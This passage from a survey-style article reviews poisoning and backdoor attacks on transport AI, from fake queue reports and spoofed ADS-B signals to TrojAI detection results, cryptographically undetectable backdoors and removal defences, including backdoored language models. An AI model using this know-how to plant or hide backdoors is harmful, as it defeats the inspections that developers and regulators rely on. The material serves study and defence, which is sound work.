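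Most experiments on traffic signals attack controllers that are already trained. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), a group of vehicles sends false information to a trained controller to shorten their own journeys. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, needed only one attacker, who exaggerated the queue on one approach to a junction. They simulated a real junction in Cologne with a controller that relies on radio reports from vehicles. When the attacker invented up to 20 vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from about 5 seconds to between 15 and 17. An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the longest possible queue did as much damage as one who had trained a copy of it.

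This is an evasion attack, since the controller's weights stay fixed. It would become poisoning if the attacker meant the false reports to influence a controller that keeps learning from them. The controller in this study learns from a reward based on total waiting time $W$ in seconds and total queue length $Q$ in vehicles:

$$r_t=\frac{W_{t-\Delta t}-W_t}{200}+\frac{Q_{t-\Delta t}-Q_t}{40}$$

The simulator calculates both from the true traffic. A junction without other sensors would have to calculate them from the reports, so false reports would corrupt the reward as well as the input. The controller could then learn to give green time to cars that don't exist. Saleh and colleagues cite work in which Ren and colleagues interfere with a signal controller's reward, which is closer to poisoning than falsifying queue reports.

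Either kind of attack has a limited effect on safety here, because the controller can choose only among eight signal phases, none of which gives conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. A backdoor could still delay an ambulance.

### When a false traffic jam becomes poisoning

Navigation services collect positions from phones, so anyone with enough phones can fake traffic. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin and, by his account, made Google Maps show a jam on nearly empty streets. Attackers don't need real phones. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) used software scripts that the navigation service Waze accepted as separate devices. Google Maps was already taking selected reports, such as accidents, from Waze, so a false report might have reached users of both services. *Exploiting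 Social Navigation* (2014) had already concluded that such attacks need few resources.

These demonstrations fed false data to a live service and were not meant to change what a model learns. Some researchers use "poisoning" more broadly. In *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, for example, Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024) use "data poisoning" to describe misdirecting traffic with falsified data. In the strict sense, a false jam, like the false satellite positions logged at the bus depot, counts as poisoning only if a model later trains on it and the attacker intended that.

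A single false jam would probably change such a model's predictions very little. Suppose a service predicts the speed on a street at 5 p.m. on Tuesdays by averaging the past 52 Tuesdays. If the true speed is always 50 km/h and an attacker makes it look like 10 km/h once, the prediction falls by less than 1 km/h. The attacker would have to repeat the false jam for months to make drivers avoid the street. A backdoor would also need a recognisable signal before each false jam, so that the model could learn to connect the two.

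Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, study deliberate poisoning of this kind of crowdsourced data. Their attacker first decides which faulty model $y^*$ they want, such as one that classifies trucks as bicycles, and then looks for small changes to the training data that produce it:

$$\min_x\ |S(x)-y^*|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-\bar{x}\|\le\delta$$

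Here $\bar{x}$ is the original data, $S(x)$ is the model that training on $x$ produces, and $\delta$ limits the changes. Transport models often obey fixed rules, such as a minimum green time, which can make $S(x)$ change direction abruptly as the data changes. Standard attacks then fail because they follow a smooth slope, and the paper develops a method that still works. The attack has no trigger, so the model is faulty all the time. The simulated target was a simple model that detects lane changes from phone trajectories. The attacker knew the model and all its training data, whereas a stranger contributing journeys from a few phones would know neither.

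### Aircraft and ships that report their own positions

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through a system called ADS-B, which gives receivers no way to authenticate messages. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) notes that cheap, widely available radios can transmit false messages over long distances. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that an attacker on the ground can invent an aircraft or replay an old flight, and an attacker in the air can use another aircraft's identity.

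Archives of these broadcasts also serve as training data. *VizADS-B* (2019) trained a detector of false messages on flights from OpenSky, a free archive. The detector turns flight data into images and learns to reconstruct normal ones. In simplified form, it calculates

$$e(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. An invented aircraft should be hard to reconstruct, so a large $e(x)$ suggests an attack. If the archive already contained many similar invented aircraft, the detector might learn to reconstruct them too, and $e(x)$ would stay small.

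None of these three studies tested this possibility. *VizADS-B* added five kinds of false data to its test sets, about 100 times each, but did not change the training data. Researchers could fairly easily put the same false flights into the training set and see how many it takes before the detector stops reacting. Attackers would find it harder to add false flights, because a genuine aircraft at cruising height is within range of receivers across a wide area, and an archive could reject flights that too few receivers had detected.

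Digitally signing the broadcasts would not solve the whole problem, because an aircraft with a spoofed satellite receiver would still send a false position with a valid signature.

Ships use a similar system, AIS, which also lacks authentication. Some crews falsify their own positions to hide illegal fishing or evade sanctions. They want to deceive whoever is watching at the time, so the archive of their signals is not poisoned in the strict sense. A model trained on it could still learn that false tracks are normal. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes poisoning among the attacks that testers should try on a ship's AI, and gives the example of an intruder who adds junk to one class of training data so that the model fails to recognise that class. That attack targets an object classifier and has little bearing on AIS.

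Models that detect runways or ships in camera images could in principle learn a backdoor, as lane detectors can. The lane-detection experiments make this plausible, but they can't show how large or reliable the effect would be in the air or at sea.

### Railways and the lack of evidence

There is even less evidence on rail. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2023), analysed 98 publicly reported incidents in aviation, shipping, rail and road transport between January 2021 and October 2022. Attacks on railways mainly affected ticketing, passenger services and mobile apps. ENISA received no reliable information about any cyberattack affecting transport safety, though it described publicly disclosed incidents as "just the tip of the iceberg".

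Poisoning a railway model would probably require an insider's help. A railway or its contractor films the track and labels the pictures, so outsiders have few chances to contribute data. But serious faults are rare, and a track-inspection model may have only a few hundred pictures of cracked rails to learn from. A dishonest labeller who marked 50 of them as sound would corrupt a large share of those examples. Conventional signalling is less exposed because it follows fixed rules that engineers write and check.

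### How the four fields compare

The table compares road traffic management with aviation, shipping and rail. The entries on retraining and supervision are judgements about how such systems usually work, because the experiments do not measure either.

| Field | Can outsiders add data? | Likely retraining | Human supervision | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Yes, through phones and vehicle reports | Frequent, because traffic patterns change | Little at each junction | Backdoors in simulation and in forecasts; evasion of signal controllers |
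| Aviation | Yes, through ADS-B | Rare on board, where certification makes changes costly; easier on the ground | Pilots and controllers, with radar as a second source | Spoofing and its detection |
| Shipping | Yes, through AIS | Varies between operators | Crew with radar, but less on autonomous ships | A testing framework that covers poisoning |
| Rail | Rarely | Occasional, as inspection data accumulates | Drivers, signallers and track inspectors | No clear poisoning experiment |

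Road traffic looks easiest to poison, because outsiders can supply data and frequent retraining gives them repeated chances. Such retraining can also help the defender, since a model that forgets old data may lose a backdoor once the attacker stops supplying poisoned data. Aviation and shipping accept data just as openly, but a false track has to mislead people who have other instruments. In both, human supervision is weakest against a poisoned anomaly detector, because the detector fails by not raising an alarm, which leaves a controller with no particular reason to check the radar.

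## Why tests and explanations can miss a poisoned model

A developer can check a finished model by running it on test images or by looking inside it for a planted rule. A model with a backdoor gets used on the road only if both kinds of check miss the backdoor. People often blame such misses on low explainability, a term they use for several problems that hide poisoning to different degrees.

### Three meanings of low explainability

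Low explainability, or opacity, usually means that nobody can read a model's rule from its weights. An engineer could print the weights of the toy sign reader, with the score $s=w\cdot x+vz$, and ask why a yellow sticker counts so heavily against "stop". A real sign reader may have millions of weights, and no single one stands for stickers. This helps hide poisoning, because engineers can't use the most direct check, which is to read the weights.

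People also call a model unexplainable when they can't trust the explanation of a particular output. Software can draw a picture of what supposedly influenced the output, but the picture may be wrong. A wrong picture hides poisoning only from someone who relies on it, such as an inspector who sees a reassuring picture and stops looking.

A supplier may refuse to show a carmaker the model's weights or training data, and a carmaker may refuse to show them to a regulator. This secrecy keeps outsiders from finding poison, but the supplier can still look for it. Secrecy matters most when the attacker is the supplier or someone who works there. A contract or a law could require disclosure, but the weights would still be unreadable.

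### The chance that a test contains the trigger

Suppose that a share $q$ of all road images contains the trigger, and that a developer tests the model on $n$ images drawn at random. Each image lacks the trigger with probability $1-q$, so all $n$ lack it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

If the trigger appears in one image in 10 million and the test set has a million images, then

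$$P=1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

More than nine times out of ten, the test images don't include the trigger, so the score doesn't measure how the model would respond to it. A 95% chance of including the trigger would require about 30 million images, because the number of images $n$ has to be roughly $3/q$, where $q$ is the chance that any one image contains the trigger.

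The true chance is probably lower, because test images often come from video and so are far from independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second records a million in 28 hours, and dozens in a row may show the same sign.

Even if one triggered image gets into the test set and the model misreads it, the error is easy to overlook. The sign readers trained in *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) classified about 95% of clean German road signs correctly. At that accuracy, a model would make 50,000 ordinary errors on a million images, and the trigger would add one more. Sorting the errors by type may not help much. If the model would misread 50 stop signs as speed limits without the trigger, chance would often move that count up or down by seven or so, so 51 would look normal. An engineer who opened the picture would see a stop sign with a sticker on it and might reasonably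 blame the sticker for covering part of the sign, since clean models make that kind of mistake too.

If the fault were accidental, this rarity would be somewhat reassuring, because cars in service would encounter it about as rarely as in testing. But an attacker can place the trigger at a busy junction whenever they like.

A trigger that appears on one in 10 million signs would still be a careless choice. A fleet whose cameras read 100 million signs a day would encounter it about ten times daily, and someone might notice the pattern. A careful attacker would choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, so that $q$ is practically zero. No realistic amount of ordinary test driving would then reveal the backdoor, and checks on live inputs would have to catch the trigger in service.

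Developers can do much better by adding objects to signs. If they paste the right sticker onto 100 stop signs and the backdoor works 90% of the time, they get about 90 identical errors, too many to mistake for noise. But they have to guess the sticker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that work only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. A computer can test 1,000 shapes in ten colours and five positions on 40 kinds of sign, which is 2 million combinations. This would probably catch the simplest sticker backdoors, but it would miss any trigger not on the list, such as two cars overtaking at once.

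Ordinary test results can also contain clues unrelated to the trigger. For example, one of Gu and colleagues' backdoored models lost 12 points of accuracy on speed-limit signs.

### When one model contains billions of others

Some neural networks, called SuperNets, can run as any of many smaller networks that share weights. The usual design allows up to $10^{19}$ of these subnetworks. A car might use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm, when it drives slowly anyway, and a faster, less accurate one in sunshine.

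Oygenblik and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can largely confine a backdoor to a chosen subnetwork. Ordinary poisoning spread to practically all the subnetworks, so testing almost any one would have exposed it. If the backdoor is confined, a developer who tests one subnetwork and finds nothing learns little about the others.

To estimate how much work checking takes, the researchers carried out 12 attacks on a sign reader and examined 1,000 random subnetworks after each. The backdoor was detectable in 4 to 67 of them, depending on the attack, so a developer would have to test an average of 15 to 250 subnetworks to find one that revealed it. The mean number of tests across the 12 attacks is 66, which is the basis for the paper's claim that checking takes 66 times as much work. A few extreme cases raise the mean, and the median is about 30.

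However, 66 is only the average number of subnetworks that must be tested to find one that reveals the attack. The formula for test images also applies here, with $q=1/66$ as the share of subnetworks that reveal it. Testing 66 gives a 64% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires testing about 200.

A carmaker could avoid most of this work by limiting the car to, say, five subnetworks and testing all of them. Each test would still need a way to find a backdoor in an ordinary network.

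The publicity went well beyond the experiments. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes attackers who take over a self-driving taxi when it rains, hold the passengers hostage and threaten to crash it. The researchers tested image classifiers on two public collections, one of German road signs and one of small pictures of everyday things such as aeroplanes, using a coloured square as the trigger. They did not attack a vehicle, real or simulated, and making a model misread a sign doesn't give an attacker control of the steering. The news item also gives a success rate of 99%, but the rates on road signs ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the subnetwork.

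### What a saliency map can show

A saliency map is a picture showing which parts of an input an explanation method says influenced the model's output. One common method multiplies each input value by the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as that value changes:

$$A_j=x_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}$$

The toy sign reader outputs "stop" when its score is positive. Suppose the shape and colour of a particular stop sign together contribute $+4$ and the sticker's weight is $v=-10$. Without the sticker, the score is 4 and the output is "stop". With it, the score is $4-10=-6$ and the output is "speed limit". The map gives the sticker $-10$ and divides the $+4$ among the other features, so an engineer who looked at it would immediately see what caused the error.

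Maps of real networks are messier, but they can work the same way. *Explainability Matters* (2021) compared maps for medical images with and without a trigger. The trigger changed the map, and maps taken from the middle of the network located the trigger more precisely than maps from its last layers. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used 36 backdoored models to test seven explanation methods. Someone who planted the trigger knows which pixels caused the error, so a good method ought to highlight those pixels.

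The toy example also shows the main weakness of these maps. On a sign without the sticker, $z=0$, so the sticker's contribution is $0\times(-10)=0$ and the map shows no trace of the backdoor. *Rethinking interpretation* (2023) argues that, for image models in general, a map of one image can't identify a backdoor if nobody knows whether the trigger is in the image. It proposes instead mapping what the model associates with a whole class, without using any particular image. In a backdoored model, such maps of the class "castle" contained recognisable traces of the trigger. The study covered only visible triggers.

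Single-image maps are therefore more useful for investigating a failure than for preventing one. If a car misreads a stop sign and saves the image, an investigator may be able to use a map to find the sticker that triggered the error.

Researchers have also built backdoored models whose saliency maps conceal the trigger, and *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) shows that a backdoor can target the map itself. A map that highlights an odd sticker is still a good reason to investigate, but a normal-looking map is weak evidence that the model is sound. How weak depends on how much control an attacker could have had over training. The 2020 paper assumes that the victim downloads a malicious model, so the attacker controls its training. A labeller who can only change a few hundred labels would probably find it much harder to control the explanations as well.

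An investigator who suspects the sticker can cover it and run the model again. If the answer changes back to "stop", the sticker affected the answer, even if the map didn't highlight it.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for the trigger without needing a picture of it. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 and tried on images including traffic signs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains the observation behind it. Making a model read a stop sign as a "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the picture, but a backdoored model has learnt to make that switch when only a few pixels change.

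For each class $t$, the software looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign ordinary images to that class. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $p$ is the pattern on the patch, $m$ is a mask that is close to 1 where the patch covers the image and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when patched images get the label $t$. The second penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. If most classes need a patch of about 400 pixels and "speed limit" needs only 40, the developer has a suspect class and a rough picture of the trigger.

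The method needs the weights and some clean images, but no poisoned ones. It repeats the search for every class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports 14.6 seconds per class on a face-recognition model with 1,286 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, a traffic-sign model with 43 classes would take about ten minutes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that detection can take several days for some networks.

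The search also assumes that the trigger is a patch that works on images of every class, so it may miss a sticker that affects only stop signs. According to the 2020 review, it becomes less effective as triggers get larger. A trigger that tints the whole picture may therefore be especially hard for it to find.

Neural Cleanse can also find triggers that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse produced patches with high success rates for any class, including unpoisoned ones. One patch for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable output. In other cases the search got stuck and missed the simple patches it was designed to find. The paper proposes a calibrated version to deal with both problems.

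### What the TrojAI programme found

The TrojAI programme tested methods like this in blind trials over several years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection software, and the organisers ran it on models that the teams had never seen. The software had access to each model but not its training data, which is much like the position of a carmaker that buys a finished sign reader. In the early rounds, the models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon.

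The organisers' main measure became the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the highest AUC that any listed team achieved with trigger reconstruction, and the number of clean models that at least half of the teams wrongly flagged. The false-alarm count uses each team's best entry, whatever its method.

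| Round | Task | Highest AUC with trigger reconstruction | Clean models flagged by at least half the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 7 of 50 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 2 of 72 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | 11 of 144 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | 6 of 144 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 8 of 72 |
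| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 1 of 108 |

These are good scores, though one team managed only 0.61 in the February 2021 round. But an AUC isn't a detection rate, because the number of backdoors a developer catches depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. As a rough conversion, if the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 can catch 84% of the poisoned models while wrongly flagging 16% of the clean ones.

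The detector's usefulness depends on how common poisoning is. Half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, so with those rates a flag would be right 84% of the time. If only one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the same detector flags about 160 clean models per 1,000. Because it also misses some poisoned models, only about one flag in 190 is right. A clean result is still useful, since it lowers the chance of poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000, but a developer who scrapped every flagged model would scrap many good ones.

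Several teams flagged the same clean models, so some of the false alarms seem to come from the models themselves. Reese and colleagues found that these models had often had stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it resists evasion attacks. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and they don't claim that the training caused the false alarms. If it did, a carmaker that trained its sign reader to resist evasion would also make it harder to show that the reader isn't poisoned.

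The organisers also searched each of the models from September 2022 for small patches that made it misread a sign. Some patches worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models, on a kind of sign that had a planted trigger. Of these, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. But when the organisers excluded such cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. A working patch therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it. The accidental link between green bands and 30 km/h signs would raise the same difficulty.

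TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. The software typically learns these patterns from models already known to be clean or poisoned. Weight analysis is quick and works best on small models. Reese and colleagues explain that it works poorly when a large network performs a simple task, because the spare weights leave room to hide a backdoor. This may well apply to a large network that only reads road signs. Few carmakers will have hundreds of clean and poisoned copies of their own lane detector for the software to learn from.

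Detection software also tended to work best on the round it was built for. One team did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, although all three rounds involved image classification. Another team's software, however, became more general over time.

Results on language models give some idea of what to expect from the vision-language models in experimental driving systems. In the April 2024 round, two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 with trigger reconstruction, but there were only 12 test models, and the triggers were fixed phrases that the poisoned models tended to complete by themselves. The organisers then tried the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on new models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Some scores dropped considerably, the worst to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions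 about a text, unreliable backdoors had been nearly as easy to detect as reliable ones, so it isn't clear how general the problem is.

An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor, because a sticker that triggers it in one passing car in five would still affect many cars on a busy road.

### Whether people recognise what the software finds

A developer who reconstructs a trigger still has to identify it. The 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition, which Reese and colleagues describe, tested this on an image classifier with 16 backdoors, some known and some secret. Competitors turned the model's weights into pictures of the triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

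The TrojAI organisers entered a method called FEUD, which came second on average. It reconstructs a trigger, uses one model to describe the result in words, and uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly. Its published results cover 12 triggers.

| Kind of trigger | Share of people who identified each one | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures pasted on, such as a clownfish | 92%, 82%, 45%, 17% | 59% |
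| Textures over the whole image, such as wood grain | 27%, 13%, 5%, 5% | 12.5% |
| Real objects in the scene, such as a fork | 88%, 85%, 76%, 3% | 63% |

For textures, the average is exactly what guessing would give. The clownfish and the sandwich came out clearly, while the picture for the apple trigger led the software to describe someone holding a blue and green object. People recognised three of the four real objects, which is encouraging for transport because a road attacker would want that kind of trigger. But the competitors knew that the model contained backdoors and knew these 12 triggers in advance. The competition measured how well people could recognise a trigger, and included no clean models to test for false alarms.

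Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect from a model's internal activity when a backdoor is operating. On TrojAI's language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. Like a saliency map of a single image, a probe can reveal a backdoor only when the trigger is present.

### How much of the blame belongs to opacity

Opacity arguably isn't the main reason backdoors pass tests. The chance that at least one of $n$ test inputs contains the trigger is $1-(1-q)^n$, which doesn't depend on how opaque the model is. If the trigger isn't in the test set, a backdoored model will pass just as easily whether it has three weights or three billion.

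Experiments on simple models support this. A backdoor barely reduced the accuracy of Khan and Abusaqer's linear digit classifier. Burbano and colleagues' PID cruise control has only three adjustable numbers, yet an automated search nearly missed its backdoor.

A good test can also expose a backdoor in an opaque model. A developer who tested the model on stop signs with coloured squares pasted on them would have caught Gu and colleagues' yellow-square backdoor without understanding the model's weights.

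With the simple models, people have a second chance to find a problem that tests miss. A frequency plot exposes the cruise control's resonance, and a picture of the digit classifier's weights would probably show where the white square goes. Someone has to think of looking, but there is a manageable amount to look at.

Even a readable rule can be false and look sensible. Suppose a dishonest labeller marks rails with short cracks near welds as sound, and a railway uses the labels to train a model that consists of written rules. The railway's engineers might read "ignore cracks under 8 mm near a weld" and accept it, assuming the inspection data had shown such cracks to be harmless. To reject the rule, they would need to know something about cracked rails from a source other than the poisoned data.

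So a backdoor gets through testing mainly because its trigger is rare, and the model's opacity then makes it hard to rule out. An engineer can read a short list of rules and confirm that none of them involves stickers, but for a large network can only list the stickers used in the tests and the patches found by the search. For some specially constructed backdoors, there are proofs that no practical search would succeed.

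## Whether a hidden trigger can be impossible to detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that no practical test can find certain backdoors. The attacker in these proofs is a company that trains a model for a customer. Most people who could poison a transport model have far less power than such a company, so the proofs may not apply to them.

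### What "undetectable" means here

Suppose a carmaker orders a sign reader from such a company. The company can train it honestly, or it can run a second procedure that produces a backdoored model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can use it to work out a small change to any picture that flips the model's answer. This change is the trigger, and it may differ from one picture to the next. The proofs deal with two-way decisions, such as "stop sign" or "not a stop sign".

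Now suppose an inspector receives either an honest model $h$ or a backdoored one $\tilde h$, without knowing which. The inspector runs any test $A$, which outputs 1 for "backdoored". The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in a feasible time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \varepsilon(n)$$

The attacker chooses $n$, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. As $n$ grows, $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or one divided by any other fixed power of $n$. A time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For large $n$, the inspector would do almost no better than guessing, and every practical detector would have an AUC, the measure TrojAI used, of about 0.5.

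The two models still differ, and a computer with unlimited time could tell them apart, just as it could break most encryption.

Undetectability also depends on the inspector's access to the model. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs can't detect it, and white-box undetectable if even an inspector with every weight can't. These terms describe the inspector's access here, but in a threat model they describe the attacker's. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because an inspector with the weights can also run every black-box test.

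### A signature as the trigger

The black-box proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The attacker places a signature check alongside the original model:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker writes a signature into small details of the input. The model contains only the public key, so an inspector who ran a billion pictures through it would almost certainly never produce a valid signature, however cleverly they chose the pictures and whatever stickers they added.

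This method works for any model and needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor is also hard to copy, because seeing some triggered pictures doesn't let anyone else make new ones.

The proof doesn't show that the signature check itself is hidden, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise it. An inspector with the weights couldn't find a picture that triggers the backdoor, but might notice that part of the network is doing cryptography instead of reading signs.

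A signature would also be difficult to use on a road, because the model has to receive it almost exactly and a camera in a moving car records slightly different numbers in every frame. According to the paper, error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise, but the paper includes no experiments with cameras. An intruder who could edit the digital image inside the car would avoid this problem, but could then probably make the model misread the image without a backdoor.

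### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

The white-box proof covers a much simpler kind of model, called a random Fourier feature network:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The computer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and leaves them unchanged, so training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker uses the genuine data and the agreed training program, but rigs the random draw so that, for a secret vector $k$, every product $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by a number of full turns plus half a turn. Because $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, this reverses the sign of every term in the sum, and therefore of the answer.

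The rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of telling them apart would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption methods on them. If they are right, the inspector with all the weights and the training data can do no better than guess. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights and a different activation function (ReLU). That proof assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few of many noisy measurements, a problem known as sparse PCA.

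This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor because the key $k$ is the same for every input. Anyone with a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

The white-box proof doesn't cover a modern lane detector, which has many layers that all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that much training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the restriction to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution as a key limit of the work.

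*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to more general networks by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The form of obfuscation it needs is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the result to modern image networks, but calls its claim of undetectability conjectural. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of undetectability, which would hold even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

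### Controlling the training or only the data

A labeller who marks 200 stop signs as speed limits can't insert a signature check or rig the random numbers. The labeller also leaves false labels in the training set, where they can be found, while the white-box attacker leaves no such evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues remark, without proving it, that backdoors planted by data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable" in the white-box sense, because existing defences look for statistical traces of poisoned examples.

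Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that defenders can't reconstruct. Let $V(x)=1$ if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker may choose the kinds of input in the training set, but $V$ can affect training only through the labels. The starting weights and random choices can't depend on $V$.

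If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model that responds to triggered inputs and hardly ever to others, the training process has learnt $V$ from $m$ examples. A defender who has $m$ similar examples, each correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same process and obtain a copy of the rule that is about as accurate. This proves that nobody can use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn. So a poisoner, unlike the signature's owner, can't have a trigger rule that works reliably but that others can't reconstruct.

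Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, all 16 numbers mattered and each had its own secret multiplier. The table shows accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing gives 50%.

| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's copies |
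|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models correctly classified 82% to 87% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The result depends heavily on the defender having marked examples. A carmaker that doesn't suspect a yellow square has no pictures marked "this one sets off the backdoor", and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply representative examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear, and a trigger-reconstruction tool supplied candidate examples. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with the correct answers. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.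 The tool was also given the malicious output to search for, which a carmaker usually wouldn't know.

Kaneko claims the result only for backdoors taught with false labels and excludes attacks that also tailor the training inputs to a secret rule, as some clean-label poisoning might. None of the experiments used images or driving data.

The 2022 theorems remain valid because they concern attackers who alter the model directly or tamper with its random numbers. Kaneko's proof rules out one way of extending them to attackers who poison training data. But reconstructing a trigger's rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a trigger.

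### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without looking for them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, we pick a random number, say 38. The program computes $7+38$, which is 45, and $5-38$, which is 67 modulo 100. It then adds 45 and 67, which gives 12. Because 38 was random, each of these sums is unlikely to be one that the program gets wrong. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets $7+5$ wrong.

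A local mitigator does something similar for one input at a time. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the inputs, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at $x^*$. The mitigator picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, at distances $r$ and $r'$ in the same direction, and asks the model for its outputs there, $f$ and $f'$. It then calculates where the line through those outputs would be at $x^*$:

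$$y^*=\frac{r'f-rf'}{r'-r}$$

The mitigator chooses the points so that each one, on its own, is as random as an ordinary input. A model that is right on most inputs is therefore probably right at both points. The mitigator repeats the calculation many times and takes the median of the results.

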